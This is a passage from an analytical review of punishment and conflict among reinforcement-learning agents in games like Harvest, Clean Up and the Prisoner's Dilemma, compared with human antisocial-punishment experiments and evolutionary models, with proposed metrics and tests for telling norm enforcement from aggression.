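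This is good evidence that an agent will conserve a patch it can keep to itself. It is weaker evidence about groups in which every agent has a beam, because the armed agent only had to defend its territory against unarmed ones. The other eleven agents did not adopt its restraint and still went through the tragedy of the commons in the slightly smaller area left to them.

### Walls and inequality

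In another experiment, all twelve agents had beams and the map gave some of them an advantage instead. Perolat and colleagues built four maps, each with four apple-growing regions:

- On the first, walls enclosed each region and left a single entrance.
- The second also had single entrances, but the apples in one region were closer together and therefore regrew faster.
- On the third, each region had two additional entrances.
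- The fourth had no interior walls.

Outcomes were less equal on the maps where one player could more easily keep the others out. To find out whether the same agent stayed on top, the experimenters picked the agent that had earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes and followed it through the rest of training. Only the later episodes are informative, because the agent was chosen for its success in the early ones. It had no lasting advantage on the maps with several entrances or no walls. On the first map, it stayed ahead for a while before the others caught up, and on the map with one rich region, the others never caught up.

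Perolat and colleagues attribute the early lead to one agent's luck in being the first to learn how to exclude others. The lead lasted only on the second map, plausibly because agents that learned later on the first map could take over another region that was just as good.

The *Melting Pot* test suite includes maps based on this idea. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), the report on the first version, explains that an agent controlling the entrance to a room has an incentive not to over-harvest the room. For the later version, Agapiou and colleagues write that such rooms turn a hard group problem into separate, much easier problems for single agents. They also include a map where guarding the apples takes two players, so each has to trust the other to hold its entrance and leave enough apples.

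*Should I tear down this wall?* (Kramár, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2020) offers weak support for the link between walls and inequality. The researchers changed the walls of a Harvest map 30 steps into an episode with five trained agents. Adding a wall at random raised the Gini coefficient by 0.015 on average, from a baseline of 0.314. Removing one raised the group's total score by about 2% and left inequality almost unchanged. However, these agents had a fining beam, which can't take a rival out of the game, and they had no chance to learn to exploit a new wall.

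### Who gains when one more player zaps?

Perolat and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams to compare policies that use the beam (zappers) with policies that don't. In the diagram from episode 3,000, well into the recovery, zappers earn more than non-zappers however many non-zappers there are. Zapping is therefore dominant, and the only equilibrium is for all twelve players to zap. But the group's average payoff is highest when five players zap and seven don't, so self-interest leads to more zapping than is best for the group.

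The average falls if more than seven players don't zap, so the diagram doesn't support the conclusion that zapping is simply selfish and that everyone should stop. When more than five players don't zap, replacing another zapper with a non-zapper helps the remaining zappers but hurts the other non-zappers, presumably because the apples a zapper saves by removing harvesters are worth more to them than the time they lose when it hits them.

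Some zapping therefore helps the whole group, including players who never fire. But players zap for their own gain, which they get whether or not the group already has enough zappers, so nothing keeps the number of zappers from rising above five.

In the diagram from episode 500, before the collapse, every additional non-zapper lowered the payoffs of zappers and non-zappers alike. As one would expect of independent learners, the agents were learning not to fire at this stage, even though firing would have helped the whole group.

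The diagrams don't include a player who zaps only over-harvesters, so they can't show whether such a player would do better than an indiscriminate zapper, or what a group of these selective players would earn.

### Does the recovery always come?

Two later studies trained similar agents on versions of Harvest with a removal beam and found no recovery. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) trained groups of ten deep Q-learners for 10,000 episodes as a baseline for a reputation system. The average score per agent peaked near 67 early in training, then fell to about 50, and sustainability fell from about 480 to 260. By contrast, Perolat's agents had begun to recover by episode 1,500.

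Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, also used ten independent learners and removed zapped agents for 25 steps. Peace fell during training, as it had in 2017, but the commons still collapsed. In one variant, five of the ten agents had a wider beam and zapped more effectively than the others, but the group still ended in mutual defection.

There are several possible reasons for the difference. Demir's group built its game on *Melting Pot*, where an apple's chance of regrowing is at most 0.025 per step, a quarter of the maximum in the 2017 game. In the fishery model, six players can strip the map if the regrowth rate is halved, so keeping three of twelve out of the game would no longer save it. Perolat's agents could see 20 squares ahead, which probably helped them hit rivals before they reached the apples, while Wu's could see only five squares in each direction.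 Neither study tested these explanations. But fighting evidently doesn't guarantee a recovery, which may depend on whether the beam can keep enough players out for the apples to regrow.

### Did the agents single out over-harvesters?

Perolat and colleagues don't report which agents were zapped, and their explanation of the recovery doesn't require the targets to have done anything wrong. The recovery would look like the result of norm-enforcing punishment if agents had learned to zap whoever was stripping the patches.

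The fishery model can show how little the recovery reveals about the targets. Suppose that six of the twelve players are greedy and pick at one and a half times the average rate, while the other six are sparing and pick at half of it. On average, three players are out of the game at any time. The group's harvest then depends on which three they are:

| Players out of the game | Harvest, as a share of the maximum |
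|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% |
| Three sparing players | 44% |
| Three players at random | 75% |
| Three greedy players | 94% |

Removing greedy players works best, but a group that removes only its sparing players still does far better than one that removes nobody, because a sparing player also eats some apples. In all three cases with removals, peace would be 9, and efficiency and sustainability would rise. A recovery like the one in 2017 is therefore compatible with norm-enforcing punishment, indiscriminate attack and even antisocial punishment.

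The experiment's design makes careful targeting unlikely. Each agent saw all the others in the same shade of red and, like the agents in Gathering, had no memory, so it could at most react to what another player was doing at that moment. The beam was also five squares wide and hit anyone in its path.

The incentives don't favour careful targeting either. An agent that wants the apples in front of it gains by removing whichever rival is closest to them, and that rival may be there because it has left them uneaten. A player who spares apples also makes its surroundings more attractive to others, which could lead to more attacks on it.

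Wu measured the share of hits that landed on agents with a bad reputation, which is closer to a measure of targeting. Agents could lose reputation by eating one of the last two apples in an observer's view. The share was lower for the plain Q-learners than for any group with a reputation system. This fits the idea that ordinary learners zap without much regard for conduct, but it isn't a clean test. The plain learners couldn't see anyone's reputation, and agents could also lose reputation by shooting others in good standing or just by being in sight when an observer could see no apples.

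### Property or costly conflict?

One view is that the agents developed a crude form of property. In *Beyond the Matrix*, a review that shares an author with the 2017 paper, Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024) write that agents with a beam created "effectively privatized spaces". The agents could harvest these spaces more sustainably, but the group became less equal. Perolat and colleagues note that territories have also emerged in real fisheries and in laboratory experiments where people played a similar game. On this view, agents shoot to keep others out of their territory, which gives them a reason to conserve the apples there for later harvests.

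The other view is that the agents were fighting over food and the apples recovered as a side effect. Wu roughly agrees, writing that sustainability in Harvest comes from excluding competitors, not from voluntary restraint. The Schelling diagram from late in training also supports this view, because a group in which everyone zaps has more conflict than it needs. Demir's group counts zapping a player who hasn't defected as defection.

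The property view fits the lone armed agent and the maps with single entrances, where an agent could hold an area long enough to profit from the apples it left. It has much less support on the open map with twelve armed agents, where the recovery took place. Perolat and colleagues attribute that recovery to the smaller number of active harvesters, an explanation that doesn't require territories. So although the paper contains good evidence that agents can learn to hold territory, its best-known result is probably better described as harmful conflict with a useful side effect.

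Groups can also save the apples without exclusion. According to Hertz and colleagues, people who could talk but not punish one another divided the space into areas of equal size. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that agents could take turns harvesting, which might produce just as many apples with less inequality, but say they have never seen agents learn this spontaneously.

A further experiment could distinguish between the two views on the open map by disabling the beam and having the game remove agents at random, as often as the trained agents had removed one another. If the apples recovered just as well, the number of harvesters would be enough to explain the result. If they recovered less well, it would matter whom the agents shot, or where.

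## How can punishment of cooperators be told from enforcement or plain attack?

Economists encountered this problem in people before anyone found it in learning agents. In laboratory games where players can pay to fine one another, some players fine those who gave the most to the group. The experiments offer several explanations, and they also show how hard it is to infer a motive from counts of who was fined.

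### People who fine generous players

For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter recruited 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities to play the same game for real money. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project, and each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member. Contributing a token therefore cost the contributor a net 0.6 tokens but brought the group 1.6. Each player ended a round with 20 tokens if all four kept everything and 32 if all four contributed everything.

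In one version, the round ended after players contributed. In the other, players then saw what the others had given and could assign up to ten deduction points to each of them. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3 tokens, the same as the net loss from contributing five tokens. Nobody learned who had punished them.

Herrmann and colleagues called punishment antisocial if the target had given at least as much as the punisher. Punishment of lower contributors varied only modestly between cities, but antisocial punishment varied greatly. It was rare in Boston, but in some other cities it was as harsh as the punishment of free-riders.

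Average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston when participants could punish each other, and from 4.9 to 11.5 when they could not. With punishment available, contributions were lower in cities where antisocial punishment was more common (rank correlation −0.90). The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

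Antisocial punishment is probably not the whole reason for these gaps. Players in the cities that later spent the most on it were already contributing less in the first round, before anyone had experienced punishment. But even among groups in the same city that started at the same level, an average of one more point of antisocial punishment was associated with later contributions 1.26 tokens lower, while an average of one more point of punishment for free-riders was associated with contributions 0.48 tokens higher.

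The definition is broad because it includes fining an equal, even if both players gave nothing. One of the paper's analyses covers 8,350 chances to punish a lower contributor and 19,850 chances to punish someone who gave the same or more. Every unequal pair gives one chance of each kind, so roughly 11,500 of the second kind must have been chances to punish an equal. A free-rider who fines another free-rider is an antisocial punisher by this definition, but the same act would be punishment of a defector in a study that sorts players into cooperators and defectors.

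### Revenge or competition?

Herrmann and colleagues favour revenge as the explanation for most cities. A free-rider who has been fined doesn't know who did it, but high contributors are the most likely punishers. Across all the cities, people punished antisocially more after a round in which they had received more punishment. When each city was analysed separately, the effect was highly significant in seven, weakly significant in two and not significant in the other seven.

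Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, accept that revenge accounts for most antisocial punishment in Western countries, but argue that experiments across cultures have found substantial amounts that explicit retaliation can't explain. Their view is compatible with the revenge explanation if revenge adds to an existing tendency to punish cooperators.

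Another explanation is that generous people make others look bad. In *Why hate the good guy*, Pleasant and Barclay (2018) tested this with a public goods game in which some participants competed to be chosen as partners for a later game that depended on trust. Those participants punished high contributors more than participants without a later game did. Pleasant and Barclay report that differences in contributions, confusion and moralistic punishment can't account for the result. According to *“You’re Making Us Look Bad!”*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, the analysis also addressed retaliation by players who had been fined for giving too little. This is stronger evidence of a motive than a correlation between cities, because the experimenters changed the incentive and the punishment changed with it.

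Herrmann and colleagues list other possible motives. Some players may want everyone to behave alike, and some may fine a player who contributed as much as they did to raise the whole group's contributions. Others may want to finish ahead, which a fine makes possible because it costs the target three times as much as the punisher.

Few of these motives apply to the agents in Gathering and Harvest. Agents in those games don't choose partners, so comparing badly with a cooperator does an agent no harm. The 2017 agents had no memory of earlier events, so they could not take revenge, and each learned only from its own reward, which did not depend on finishing ahead of the others. But they had an incentive that the students lacked, because their beam took a competitor away from the food.

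### What happens when anyone may punish anyone

Evolutionary models show which strategies spread in a population when successful ones are copied more often. For years, most of these models let cooperators punish defectors but not the reverse, and punishment usually kept cooperation from collapsing. Rand and Nowak also let defectors punish cooperators.

In their game, a player can cooperate, defect or stay out as a *loner*, who takes a small fixed payoff. Without punishment, the population cycles through the three strategies. Defectors spread among cooperators because they enjoy the public good without contributing to it. Once nearly everyone defects, no public good is left, so loners do better than defectors. A few cooperators who find each other among the loners then do better still.

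After each game, players may pay to punish other members of their group. Each strategy specifies one of the three actions and whether to punish cooperators, defectors and loners, which makes 3 × 8 = 24 strategies in all. Rand and Nowak computed the long-run outcome for 100,000 random settings of the costs and benefits:

| Who may punish whom | Average share of cooperation |
|---|---|
| Nobody may punish | 34% |
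| Only cooperators may punish, and only defectors | 87% |
| Anyone may punish anyone | 34% |

The benefit disappears because punishment protects whichever group uses it. Cooperators can punish the defectors who would otherwise displace them, but defectors can do the same to loners, and loners to cooperators. The cycle can therefore stop at any of the three groups. In this model, most punishment of cooperators comes from loners, which is odd because loners have chosen to stay out of the game. Rand and Nowak found some support for this in a small online experiment, where people who opted out of one game punished high contributors more in another game they had to play.

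A version of the model without loners is closer to Harvest and Clean Up because players can't opt out. In that version, defectors who punish cooperators were always the most common type.

*Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) also allows every possible strategy and reaches a similar conclusion. Players can come to coordinate their punishment of free-riders, but coordinated punishment of cooperators can undo this. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) argues that punishment of cooperators may be limited because it lowers the punisher's own payoff, so a defector does better to leave it to other defectors.

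These results don't carry over directly to learning agents. In these models, a strategy spreads if it earns more than its rivals, so giving up 1 point to make a rival lose 3 can be worthwhile even though both end up with less. For an independent learner, a fine that lowers its own payoff and changes nothing afterwards is just a loss. The models show that punishment has no built-in tendency to favour cooperators, but they don't predict that independent learners will fine cooperators.

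### Reputation and promises

If punishment can sustain any behavior, something else has to direct it at defectors. Hilbe and Traulsen (2012) argue in *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders* that reputation can do this. In their model, a donor decides whether to help a recipient, who can then give up some of its own payoff to punish the donor. A recipient's strategy is to punish only donors who refuse to help, only donors who help, all donors or none. With probability $\lambda$, the donor knows the recipient's strategy before deciding.

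Suppose that donors are opportunists, who help only if they know that refusing will bring punishment. A recipient who punishes refusals receives the benefit of help, $b$, whenever the donor knows its reputation. When the donor doesn't know, it refuses, and the recipient pays the cost of punishing, $\gamma$. A recipient who never punishes gets nothing in either case. Punishing refusals therefore pays if

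$$\lambda b > (1-\lambda)\gamma, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad \lambda > \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + b}$$

Hilbe and Traulsen derive this threshold for large populations. With their $b = 4$ and $\gamma = 1$, donors need to know whom they are dealing with only one time in five. Above the threshold, recipients quickly start punishing donors who refuse to help, and donors start to help.

Below it, hardly anyone helps, and punishing helpers becomes fairly common. With no helpers around, a readiness to punish them has no effect on payoffs, so it can spread by chance. A learning agent's response to a situation it never meets could drift in the same way. An agent that zaps the first cooperator it sees may therefore never have gained anything by doing so.

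Reputation requires players to recognise one another, which the agents in the original Harvest game couldn't do. *Emergence of Social Punishment and Cooperation through Prior Commitments* (Han, 2016) proposes a remedy that works between strangers. Before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can pay to propose a deal in which both promise to cooperate and anyone who breaks the promise pays compensation. If the other player refuses the deal, the two don't play.

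In Han's model, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 4, and punishing costs 1 and takes 3 from the target. A cooperator who punishes a plain defector ends up with −2, or −5 if the defector punishes back. When players can't make deals, defectors take over the population, and about half of them punish cooperators. A player who proposes a deal avoids anyone who won't promise to cooperate and collects compensation from anyone who breaks that promise. When both deals and punishment are possible, cooperators who punish defectors become the most common type. They profit from deals that others propose, without paying to propose any.

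### Counting chances as well as zaps

To tell whether a learning agent targets cooperators, we have to compare the share of its hits that land on them with their share of the group. The Conversation's *Why we sometimes hate the good guy*, an article about Pleasant and Barclay's research, reports that about 20% of all punishment in such experiments falls on the most cooperative group members. If those members make up a quarter of the group, random punishment would give 25%, so 20% would mean that people punish them slightly less than chance would predict. If they make up a tenth, 20% is twice the chance rate, which would mean that people single them out.

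The missing figure is the number of times a player could have punished someone and didn't. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) provides definitions that capture this. A *sanctioning opportunity* is a situation in which one agent can reward or punish another. In the paper's games, it arises when another agent is within range of the beam and the beam is ready to fire. If the agent zaps the other with its next action, that counts as a *disapproval event*; otherwise, it counts as an *approval event*.

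These words describe an agent's behavior, not its intent. Vinitsky and colleagues compare zapping to honking a car horn, which can be a rebuke or a warning. They note that agents in their games also have reasons to zap that are unrelated to disapproval, especially competition for food.

Let $O_D$ and $O_C$ be the number of opportunities to zap defectors and cooperators, and $Z_D$ and $Z_C$ the number of times the agent took them. Its *selectivity* is then

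$$\frac{Z_D}{O_D} - \frac{Z_C}{O_C}$$

As an illustration, take an agent that has 800 chances to zap cooperators and 200 to zap defectors:

| Zaps at cooperators | Zaps at defectors | Cooperators among victims | Rate for cooperators | Rate for defectors | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 50% | 5% | 20% | 0.15 |
| 120 | 10 | 92% | 15% | 5% | −0.10 |

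In the first row, four in five victims are cooperators because four in five chances to zap were chances to zap a cooperator, and the agent treats both kinds of player alike. In the second row, half the victims are cooperators, but the agent is four times as likely to zap a defector when it has the chance. Only the third row shows antisocial punishment. Wu reported the share of hits in Harvest that land on players with a bad reputation, which has the same flaw as the share of victims in this table because it depends on how common those players are.

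Selectivity is the difference between two rates, so an agent with rates of 80% and 65% scores the same 0.15 as one with rates of 20% and 5%, although the first barely discriminates. Vinitsky and colleagues instead use the difference between the logarithms of the two rates, which depends on their ratio. But random shots during training add about the same amount to both rates, which pulls the ratio towards one and leaves selectivity unchanged, so reporting both rates is safest.

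The 800 chances are also not independent observations, since a player who stands in range for 20 steps can supply many of them. Herrmann and colleagues handled a similar problem by treating each group as a single observation. For learning agents, the equivalent unit is a separate training run.

### Where selectivity misleads

Players who behave differently also tend to stand in different places, as cleaners and free-riders do in Clean Up. An agent in that game could ignore how other players behave and zap them only to get them away from the apples. It never fires while at the river, but in the orchard it fires at one in five of the players who come within range. If all 200 of its chances to zap defectors arise in the orchard, along with 200 of its 800 chances to zap cooperators, it will zap 40 of each, as in the second row of the table. Its selectivity is then 0.15, the same as that of an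 agent that punishes free-riding.

The two agents look different when the comparison is limited to the orchard, where this one hits both kinds of player at a rate of 20%. Researchers can make the same adjustment for distance to the nearest apple, the direction a player is facing, or whether it has recently fired at the agent. Adjusting for recent fire would help identify retaliation, if the agent has some memory. In Harvest, the bias may run the other way, because the player nearest the apples may be one that has left them unpicked.

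Selectivity also depends on where researchers draw the line between cooperators and defectors. In the version of Clean Up that Vinitsky and colleagues use, a player takes on a colour when it cleans and turns grey, which marks it as a free-rider, only after eating 21 apples without cleaning again. If the cooperators in the orchard in the imaginary case above are cleaners who have come to eat, a much lower apple limit would count them as defectors. The agent would then have zapped none of 600 cooperators and 80 of 400 defectors, and its selectivity would rise to 0.20 even though it had fired exactly the same shots.

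Agents see the colours too, so a threshold like this affects them as well as the statistics. In Allelopathic Harvest, where players replant berries in one of three colours, a player takes the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats. The chance of turning grey falls as one colour comes to dominate the map. Vinitsky and colleagues introduced this rule because agents had learned to keep recolouring berries so that others wouldn't mistake them for free-riders.

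The same paper shows how closely norms and competition can resemble each other. Each agent has a classifier, a network that predicts from a single image whether the group would zap the player in view. The classifiers quickly became accurate, which Vinitsky and colleagues take as a sign that the early pattern was simple, such as zapping players of a certain colour or zapping anyone who might compete for a visible berry. A classifier can predict both equally well, although zapping by colour could be a norm and zapping competitors is aggression.

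### Tests of motive

Statistics can only narrow down why an agent fires. To identify the motive, an experimenter has to change something relevant to one motive but not another. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026) used this approach with 2,010 people in Britain and the United States. In each of six one-off games, another player either stole 20 pence or did nothing, and the participant could then pay to reduce that player's money.

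The games differed in ways that separate the motives for punishing. In most of them, spending 10 pence on punishment reduced the target's money by 30, but in one it reduced it by only 10, so punishing couldn't improve the punisher's position relative to the target. A person who punishes everyone in all the games but that one is probably competing. In another game, a computer decided whether the theft took place, so there was nobody to deter. In a third, the victim was someone other than the punisher, so the punisher had nothing to avenge. The most common strategy was never to punish. The people who did punish acted more as if they wanted to even out the money than to change anyone's behaviour.

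Agents can't explain themselves afterwards, but they are easier to experiment on than people. A researcher can stop them learning, alter the game and see what the same policy does. Several changes would help to separate an agent that fires to get rid of competitors from one that responds to how its target has behaved:

| Change | If it fires to remove competitors | If it responds to conduct |
|---|---|---|
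| Replace removal with a fine and resume training | firing should fall | firing may continue if fines change behaviour |
| Put plenty of apples in view | firing should fall | selectivity should remain |
| Give all players the same colour | little should change | selectivity should shrink or vanish |
| Give a cooperator a free-rider's colour | little should change | its treatment should change |

If an agent's attacks appear to depend on other players' conduct, it may be enforcing a norm or punishing cooperators. It is enforcing a norm if it attacks defectors more often than cooperators in similar positions, and punishing cooperators if it does the reverse.

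None of these tests is perfect. Training has to resume after the switch to a fine, because an agent that has stopped learning will keep firing out of habit. Even then, the result is ambiguous. An enforcer will also stop firing if its targets don't learn to behave better, and an attacker may keep firing because the fine drives a rival away from the apples without teaching it anything about cleaning. The test with plentiful apples works only on agents that have stopped learning, because if apples were always plentiful, nobody would need to clean and there would be no free-riding to punish.

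The colour tests seem the most informative, at least in games where colour shows past conduct. If every player looks the same and the agent still hits free-riders more often, it must be reacting to where they are or what they are doing at that moment. Swapping the colours is better still, because the game still looks familiar to the agents. Even this shows only what triggers the beam, not why the agent fires it, since an agent may zap grey players because they usually compete with it for food.

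Among studies of learning agents, two on Gathering come close to such tests. The original study varied the food supply, and Wang and colleagues gave each agent a stake in its rival's harvest. Both changes affected how often the agents fired, which is the best reason to call that behaviour aggression. Vinitsky and colleagues measured how often players of each colour got hit but didn't alter the beam, the food supply or the colours to find out why. One version of Harvest has a beam that removes players and another has a beam that fines them, but the versions differ in other ways too, so isolating the beam's effect would require switching it within one experiment.

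## Do learners punish cooperators when they may punish anyone?

It can be hard to tell who has cooperated in Harvest and Clean Up, but it is easy in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player makes one of two moves and a punisher can see which. If an agent punishes a cooperator in such a game, the payoffs and the learning process remain possible causes, because the agent can't have aimed badly or removed a rival from the apples.

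In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023, revised 2024), Dasgupta and Musolesi let agents punish anyone. They tracked punishment of defectors, which they call *just*, separately from punishment of cooperators, which they call *unjust*. These terms describe single acts, so an agent that punishes nine in ten defectors and one in twenty cooperators sometimes punishes unjustly, but its punishment still enforces the norm overall.

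### Who may punish whom

Each population has five agents. At the start of an episode, every agent is assigned a random partner or chooses one, and the pair plays ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents can punish after each round. In *partner punishment* (the paper's term is direct punishment), the two players decide whether to punish each other. In *third-party punishment*, two agents outside the pair each decide whether to punish one of the players. Populations have one kind of punishment or both, with or without partner choice, which makes six combinations. Dasgupta and Musolesi ran each one twenty times for 2,000 episodes.

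Each agent is a deep Q-learner with separate small networks for deciding whom to play with, whether to cooperate and whether to punish. The punishment network's only inputs are the last moves of the two players in the interaction the agent is judging. These inputs don't include who punished whom, so an agent can't take revenge on a particular punisher, as Herrmann's students may have tried to do.

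Punishing always costs the punisher 10 points and the target 3. If the target defected, the punisher gets some points back, and the amount depends on which of two reward schemes is in force:

| Target | Punisher's net result, first scheme | Punisher's net result, second scheme | Target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | −3 (7 back) | +2 (12 back) | 3 |
| Cooperator | −10 | −10 | 3 |

Agents also have a public reputation. It rises by 1 when they cooperate and by 2 when they punish a defector, and it falls by 1 when they defect and by 3 when they punish a cooperator. Agents that choose their partners see everyone's reputation, and a chosen agent can't refuse, so an agent with a good reputation can end up playing more games.

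### When does careless punishment pay?

Suppose an agent punishes everyone it judges, and a share $d$ of them are defectors. Under the second scheme, it earns $12d - 10$ points per punishment on average. That is positive only if

$$d > \frac{10}{12} = \frac{5}{6}$$

so more than five in six of its targets must be defectors. Under the first scheme, it earns $7d - 10$, which is negative even if everyone defects.

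An agent that discriminates to some extent can make a profit with fewer defectors around. Let $z_D$ be the rate at which it punishes defectors and $z_C$ the rate at which it punishes cooperators. Under the second scheme, its average profit per opportunity is $2d\,z_D - 10(1-d)\,z_C$, so punishment pays if

$$\frac{z_D}{z_C} > \frac{5(1-d)}{d}$$

| Share of defectors | How many times as likely the agent must be to punish a defector |
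|---|---|
| 5 in 6 | 1 (no discrimination needed) |
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 4 | 15 |
| 1 in 10 | 45 |

The more agents cooperate, the more carefully a punisher has to choose its targets. An agent that could punish only defectors would always profit, and these payoffs give no reward for punishing a cooperator. If agents still punish cooperators after training, that is therefore a failure of learning, unless the punishment brings a later benefit that outweighs the immediate loss of 10.

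### What the agents learned

Under the first scheme, agents didn't learn to punish, and no population became cooperative. Dasgupta and Musolesi had hoped that reputation and partner choice would solve the *second-order free-rider problem*, in which everyone benefits from punishment but each agent would rather leave the punishing to others. Punishing lost an agent only 3 points, and a reputation for punishing defectors could have earned those points back through extra games, but it evidently didn't.

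The design may explain why deterrence didn't make up for the loss either. With partner punishment, a player deciding whether to cooperate sees its own last move and its partner's, but not whether anyone punished it. A punished player therefore changes its behaviour only gradually, as its network learns, and by then it may be playing with someone else. The punisher loses reward immediately, and the later benefit goes to whoever meets the punished player after its behaviour has changed.

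Under the second scheme, every combination led to cooperation, but in different ways. With partner punishment, defection stayed high until about episode 350. Until about episode 185, a smaller share of punishments fell on defectors than in any other combination, and Dasgupta and Musolesi describe this as a period of pervasive unjust punishment. From about episode 140, agents began to learn that punishing defectors was profitable, and there were many defectors to punish. By about episode 265, they punished only defectors, and cooperation then rose quickly.

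Once few defectors were left to punish, punishment became rare, and cooperation levelled off slightly lower than in the other populations. After episode 750, there were also small cycles in which free-riding grew and punishment followed, but only when agents couldn't choose their partners.

Third-party punishment targeted defectors more accurately than the other kinds until about episode 210, and cooperation rose early and ended higher. But third parties never stopped punishing cooperators, and the share of their punishments that fell on defectors declined as cooperation grew. Populations with both kinds of punishment reached the highest level of cooperation in the fewest episodes, but they also kept punishing cooperators.

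Populations with both kinds of punishment also earned the least. Under the second scheme, punishing a defector lowers the population's total reward by 1 point, because the punisher gains 2 and the target loses 3. Punishing a cooperator lowers it by 13, and these populations have twice as many chances to do that. Populations with partner punishment and partner choice earned the highest total rewards, even though they cooperated a little less.

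### Did early unjust punishment hold cooperation back?

Dasgupta and Musolesi argue that the early unjust punishment discouraged agents from learning to cooperate. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from unjust punishment being common. An agent compares its payoff from cooperating with its payoff from defecting. If other agents punish both equally often, both payoffs fall by the same amount and the difference between them stays the same. Punishment pushes agents towards defection only if they are punished *more* often when they cooperate.

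That might have happened. These populations had many defectors at the time, so even random punishment would have hit a lot of them. Third parties had fewer defectors to punish, yet directed a larger share of their punishments at them. The partner punishers must therefore have been worse than the third parties at targeting defectors, and perhaps worse than random. If they only punished at random, the ordinary temptation to defect would be enough to explain the delay.

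### Why did third parties keep punishing cooperators?

Two features of the experiment could make third parties look worse than they were.

Dasgupta and Musolesi report a decline in the share of all punishments that fall on defectors. Like the shares of victims discussed earlier, this share depends on how common defectors are. For an agent that always punishes 90% of the defectors and 5% of the cooperators it judges, the share falls from 95% if half the players defect to 67% if one in ten does. The decline therefore doesn't show that third parties became less careful about whom they punish.

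The measure does show that third parties punished some cooperators, because an agent that never punishes cooperators scores 100% however rare defectors are. Partner punishers reached that score. Third parties also punished more overall at the end of training, although they had fewer defectors to punish. So the measure can explain the decline but not the difference between third-party and partner punishers.

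The other feature is random exploration, which starts at a rate of 0.89 in the punishment network and never falls below 0.2. An agent therefore chooses at random between two options on at least one decision in five, so it punishes at least 10% of the cooperators it judges, whatever it has learned. If the reported figures included these random choices, they would inevitably show continuing unjust punishment.

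They apparently don't include them. With an exploration rate of 0.2, an agent that has learned the rule perfectly punishes 90% of defectors and 10% of cooperators. If one player in ten defects, it punishes equal numbers of each:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

Yet in an appendix experiment with about 10% defectors, Dasgupta and Musolesi report that all partner punishment was just. That would be impossible if they had counted punishments caused by random exploration. They don't say they excluded these, but either they did or the stated exploration rate is wrong. They presumably measured third-party punishment in the same way, so the third parties seem to have learned to punish unjustly, or failed to unlearn it.

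However, leaving random choices out of a graph doesn't remove them from training. If agents carried out those choices, cooperators kept losing points to random punishment throughout training. The punishers lost points too. When one player in ten defects, an agent must be 45 times as likely to punish a defector as a cooperator to avoid a loss, and an agent that is only nine times as likely falls far short.

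Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation rose so fast under third-party punishment that many agents saw too few defectors to learn how profitable it was to punish them. This would explain why an agent might be slow to start punishing defectors. It explains less convincingly why agents keep punishing cooperators, because cooperators are plentiful in such a population and agents lose 10 points each time they punish one.

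Pairs in which only one player defected may better explain why agents punish cooperators. A third party sees both moves and has to learn that only its target's move matters. Where nearly everyone cooperates, it rarely meets such pairs, so it may punish the victim as well as the defector. Alternatively, a few agents may never have learned the rule while most did, which an average over five agents and twenty runs would hide. Separating unjust punishment by agent and by the other player's move would help to decide between these explanations.

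The experiment's design favours punishing defectors rather than cooperators. The environment identifies defectors, rewards agents for punishing them and lowers the reputation of anyone who punishes a cooperator. Dasgupta and Musolesi compare this to a legal system in which a central institution defines the offence and private individuals enforce the law for a reward. The results show that agents can mostly learn this rule when they are rewarded for following it, but not whether they would come up with it themselves.

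### What if punishing a cooperator pays just as well?

*Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021) removed that bias. In its games, an agent picks its own move and can also name a move to penalise. If its randomly assigned partner makes the named move, the partner loses a fixed number of points to the agent. The agent loses nothing if it guesses wrong. The same rules apply to penalties for cooperating and defecting, so an agent gains points by correctly guessing its partner's move.

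The agents, which are independent Q-learners, reached full cooperation in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma after about 500 of 4,000 steps. Schmid and colleagues then tried a public goods game with up to 128 agents, in which each cooperator contributes 1 point and the group shares twice the total. Cooperation rose above 90% with penalties and was low and unstable without them.

In a version with 64 agents and a penalty of 160 points, many agents at first defected while penalising defection. Later, about 50 agents settled on cooperating and penalising defection, about 10 cooperated but penalised cooperation, and about 4 defected and penalised cooperation. So roughly 14 of the 64 agents still punished cooperators. Random exploration can't explain this, because its rate fell to 0.0001 by the end of training.

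These 14 agents had the better strategy. About 60 of the 64 agents cooperate, so a random partner cooperates about 94% of the time. Naming cooperation therefore earns about 150 points per step, and naming defection earns about 10. Surprisingly, the other 50 agents didn't switch.

The agents may not have had time to learn. At every update, each agent changed its estimates by less than 1% of the error, and it kept separate estimates for each level of cooperation in the group. It had formed its habit of penalising defection when defectors were common and penalising them brought high rewards.

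If many more agents had switched, cooperation would have been at risk. An agent that cooperates loses less than 1 point after its share of the return, so cooperating is the better move as long as slightly more agents penalise defection than cooperation. If more agents penalise cooperation, defecting becomes the better move, and soon afterwards punishers gain by penalising defection again. Punishers do best by penalising the most common move, while players do best by avoiding the move that most punishers penalise, so there is no reason to expect the process to settle.

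Schmid and colleagues found such cycles when they analysed the two-player game. They suggest that the agents settled on cooperation anyway because exploration was declining. The high level of cooperation may therefore depend partly on when the agents stopped exploring. Training them for longer without reducing exploration would be a good test of whether cooperation lasts.

### Models in which only cooperators punish

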